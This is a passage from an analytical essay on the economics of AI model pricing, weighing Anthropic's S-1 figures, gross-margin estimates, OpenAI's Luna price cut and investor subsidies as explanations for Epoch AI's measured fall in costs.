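Zhu found that the prices of existing models barely change, and the accounts of one large seller, Anthropic, are consistent with this. Anthropic estimated that price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) attributes the reduction to new model pricing and contractual discounts. Third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, so it would have been about $17.56 billion without the price reductions if customers had used just as much. The average price cut was therefore about 3.4% in a quarter, compared with the 47% fall Epoch found for a fixed score. The figures can differ this much because most of Epoch's fall comes from customers switching to a cheaper model that is good enough, while Anthropic's customers may stay with its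 best models.

GPT-5.6 Luna is the main exception, and its 80% price cut is the best candidate for a large fall in margin. A price cut lowers gross margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the chips offsets it (PitchBook, 2026). OpenAI's two measured improvements lowered the cost of serving by about 30%. If Luna's gross margin was 80% at launch, these savings alone would have left a margin of 30% after the cut. If it was 60% at launch, the new price would be below cost, at a margin of −40%. OpenAI would break even with a launch margin of about 71%. Its unmeasured savings from load balancing would raise the margin after the cut in each case.

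Luna's price cut seems to have helped it attract customers. In the week ending 18 August, less than three weeks after the cut, Luna ranked third by tokens on the marketplace OpenRouter, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. Ranking by tokens favours cheap models, though, and OpenRouter cautions that token counts don't directly correspond to spending.

### What sellers earn

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October for its planned share sale, provides data to check some of these assumptions. Anthropic reports its revenue per dollar spent on compute. This ratio rose from 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025 to 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*. An amended filing shows that the ratio fell to 1.72 in the third quarter.

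This ratio sets a minimum for Anthropic's margin over compute, though, as Sacra notes, it does not establish a gross margin, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue in the third quarter, so the compute for serving customers cost at most 58 cents, and the margin over compute was at least 42%. The same calculation gives at least 52% for the second quarter. Including other direct costs, such as customer support, would lower these figures, while excluding the compute Anthropic used for training would raise them.

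Price competition did not cause most of the third-quarter decline. Compute spending rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. Without the $600 million of price reductions, it would have risen to 56 cents, so lower prices explain about a fifth of the increase. Anthropic attributes its operating loss that quarter to $5 billion of compute on short-term contracts, which it says costs significantly more than compute on multi-year contracts, and to $2 billion of charges for matching donations (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

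Estimates of gross margin itself come from outside the filing:

| Seller | Period | Gross margin | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 40% | Press report, which Epoch AI uses |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | From 38% to over 70% | SemiAnalysis estimate |
| Anthropic | Second quarter of 2026 | 44% | PitchBook estimate |
| Chinese sellers | Mid-2026 | 20% to 40% | UBS estimate |

Galileo Research (2026) cites the SemiAnalysis estimate, which covers the period when Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from $9 billion to $44 billion. PitchBook (2026) derived its estimate from compute data before the filing. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic's earlier guidance for the quarter put compute at 56 cents per dollar of revenue, which leaves exactly PitchBook's 44%. PitchBook therefore probably counted all compute as a cost of serving, which would make its estimate too low.

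Investors also say that margins have risen across the industry. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said the labs' gross margins had gone from clearly negative to a rumoured 50% to 60% in eighteen months, according to MBI Deep Dives' *AI Economics in the East*. Gerstner benefits if people believe this, but he probably also sees the companies' accounts.

If Anthropic's gross margin did rise from 38% to 70%, the cost of serving fell from 62% of the price to 30%. Prices would then have roughly doubled relative to costs, so the rising margin would have slowed the fall in Anthropic's prices. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that competition was lowering every seller's margins.

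But Anthropic probably sets few of the lowest prices for established scores. Its lower-cost Sonnet 5.5 sells for $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, eight to ten times as much as Luna. Chinese companies matter more at the low end of the market, and less is known about their profits. Anson Ho and Cheryl Wu's report for Epoch AI, *How do Chinese AI companies make money?*, finds that six leading Chinese companies together earn about a tenth as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Stewart's summary. We can't work out their margins from revenue alone. Because their prices are low, their share of usage could be much higher than a tenth.

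Company-wide margins can mislead here too. MiniMax, one of the six, earned 71% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 from consumer applications and the other 29% from selling model access to businesses, according to China Innovation Watch's report on its prospectus. Its overall margin therefore depends mainly on a chatbot app and a video generator, not on the token prices that Epoch tracks.

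A reasonable estimate for the cost frontier is that the first company to sell a capability earns a gross margin of 60% to 70%, and the seller of the cheapest equivalent three years later earns 20% to 40%. Prices would then fall 1.5- to 2.7-fold relative to costs over those three years, or 1.1- to 1.4-fold a year. But the starting margins come from 2026, and there are no comparable figures for 2023. If Gerstner is right that margins were negative at some point in between, changes in margins could have lowered prices by less than this, or even raised them.

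### Does an early premium explain why new scores fall fastest?

The margin data can show whether the early premium that Roodman and Bye suggest could be large enough to explain the age pattern.

If the decline slows evenly from 66% a quarter to 32% over two years, the cost falls about 350-fold in that time. At 32% a quarter throughout, it would fall only 22-fold. The early speed therefore adds a factor of 16, and for a premium to explain all of it, the gross margin would have to fall from 95% to 20%. A fall from 80% to 20% would explain half of it in log terms, and a fall from 70% to 30% would explain 31%. So a premium may well contribute, but it would have to be extraordinary to account for the whole pattern. (Margins on a company's newest model may of course be higher than its average.)

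The strongest case for a premium is Du's comparison of DeepSeek-R1, which cost $0.55 per million input tokens, with OpenAI's o1, which cost $15. Du also finds that the typical reasoning model cost 19 times as much as other models in late 2024, half as much in early 2025, and 23 times as much in the next quarter. This would fit a premium that disappears when a rival arrives and returns with the next advance.

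But the price gap is too wide for margins alone to explain. If DeepSeek earned a 30% gross margin, R1 cost about 39 cents per million input tokens to serve. OpenAI's margin would have had to be 97% for o1 to cost the same. At a more plausible margin of 80%, o1 would have cost $3 to serve, nearly eight times as much as R1. Du's comparison shows that reasoning models don't have to be expensive to serve, but o1 could still have been expensive.

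That points to the other explanation for the age pattern, that the first model to reach a score is an expensive model running at high effort. If this is the main reason costs fall fast at first, the number of tokens used should fall quickly even when the price per token doesn't, as happened between o4-mini and GPT-5.2 on FrontierMath. A disappearing premium would have lowered the price per token instead.

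The later slowdown could also mean that easy savings run out. If a model reasons for 7,500 tokens, developers can cut that 25-fold, as o3 and Luna seem to illustrate, but the same cut to a 300-token answer would leave only 12 tokens. Similarly, developers can replace a very large model with a medium-sized one more easily than they can shrink a model that is already small.

Open models can help separate these explanations because hosts compete to sell them almost from the start, so their prices should include little premium. If costs at a new score fall just as quickly among open models alone, the cause is mostly technical. If the early fall is much slower, a premium on closed models becomes a more likely explanation. Roodman and Bye have published their data, so someone could run this test.

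### Do investors subsidise the price?

To allow for investors' subsidies, Nils Lehr suggests adding AI companies' operating losses to their prices, and expects the decline to look much flatter.

A subsidy lowers prices, but it makes them keep falling only if it keeps growing. For subsidies to contribute even a 1.5-fold price drop each year for three years, a company that started at break-even would have to end up charging about 30 cents for every dollar it spends on serving the model.

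Losses on serving also differ from losses due to training. A company that spends 10 cents on an answer and charges 5 loses more money with each additional customer. A company that spends 5 cents and charges 10 can still lose money overall if it spends heavily on training its next model, but each additional customer reduces that loss.

Anthropic's 2025 results appear to be of this kind. Epoch AI uses press reports to estimate that the company had $4.5 billion of revenue and spent $9.7 billion, including $2.7 billion on inference and $4.1 billion on training. Customers paid Anthropic about $1.67 for every dollar it spent on inference, while investors covered much of the training and other costs. The figures are projections from late in the year, and Epoch AI calculated the inference spending from the reported 40% margin.

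Applying Lehr's adjustment to Anthropic's total revenue and expenses would make the price decline look steeper. Anthropic's expenses were about 2.2 times its revenue in 2025. In the first nine months of 2026, its operating loss was $1.26 billion on $33.2 billion of revenue, so its expenses were only 1.04 times revenue. Adding the losses would therefore roughly double its 2025 prices but barely change its 2026 prices.

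OpenAI is the more favourable case for Lehr. TensorFeed reports that OpenAI lost $1.22 for each dollar of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, on revenue of $5.7 billion, so its full costs were 2.22 times its revenue. Suppose that OpenAI broke even in 2023 and that all its prices would now have to rise 2.22-fold to cover its costs. The three-year fall would shrink from 2,197-fold to about 990-fold, still 10-fold a year. The real correction is probably smaller, because OpenAI was also losing money in 2023.

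A company's net loss is a poor measure of how much it subsidizes its customers. Anthropic lost $104 billion in the first nine months of 2026, but $94 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. The difference of about $10 billion is less than Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026, so investors' cash cannot have paid for much of what its customers used.

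These totals could hide subsidies on particular products. A company might sell its cheapest model at a loss and make up the money on its most expensive one, which would directly affect Epoch's cost frontier. Luna is an obvious candidate, but OpenAI has not published the model's margin. Suppliers could also subsidize a company they partly own by selling it compute cheaply. Google, for example, is both an investor in Anthropic and one of its largest suppliers.

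Lehr's objection fits free chatbots and flat-rate subscriptions better, since heavy users of those can cost far more than they pay. Epoch instead measures what customers pay per token, and usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026.
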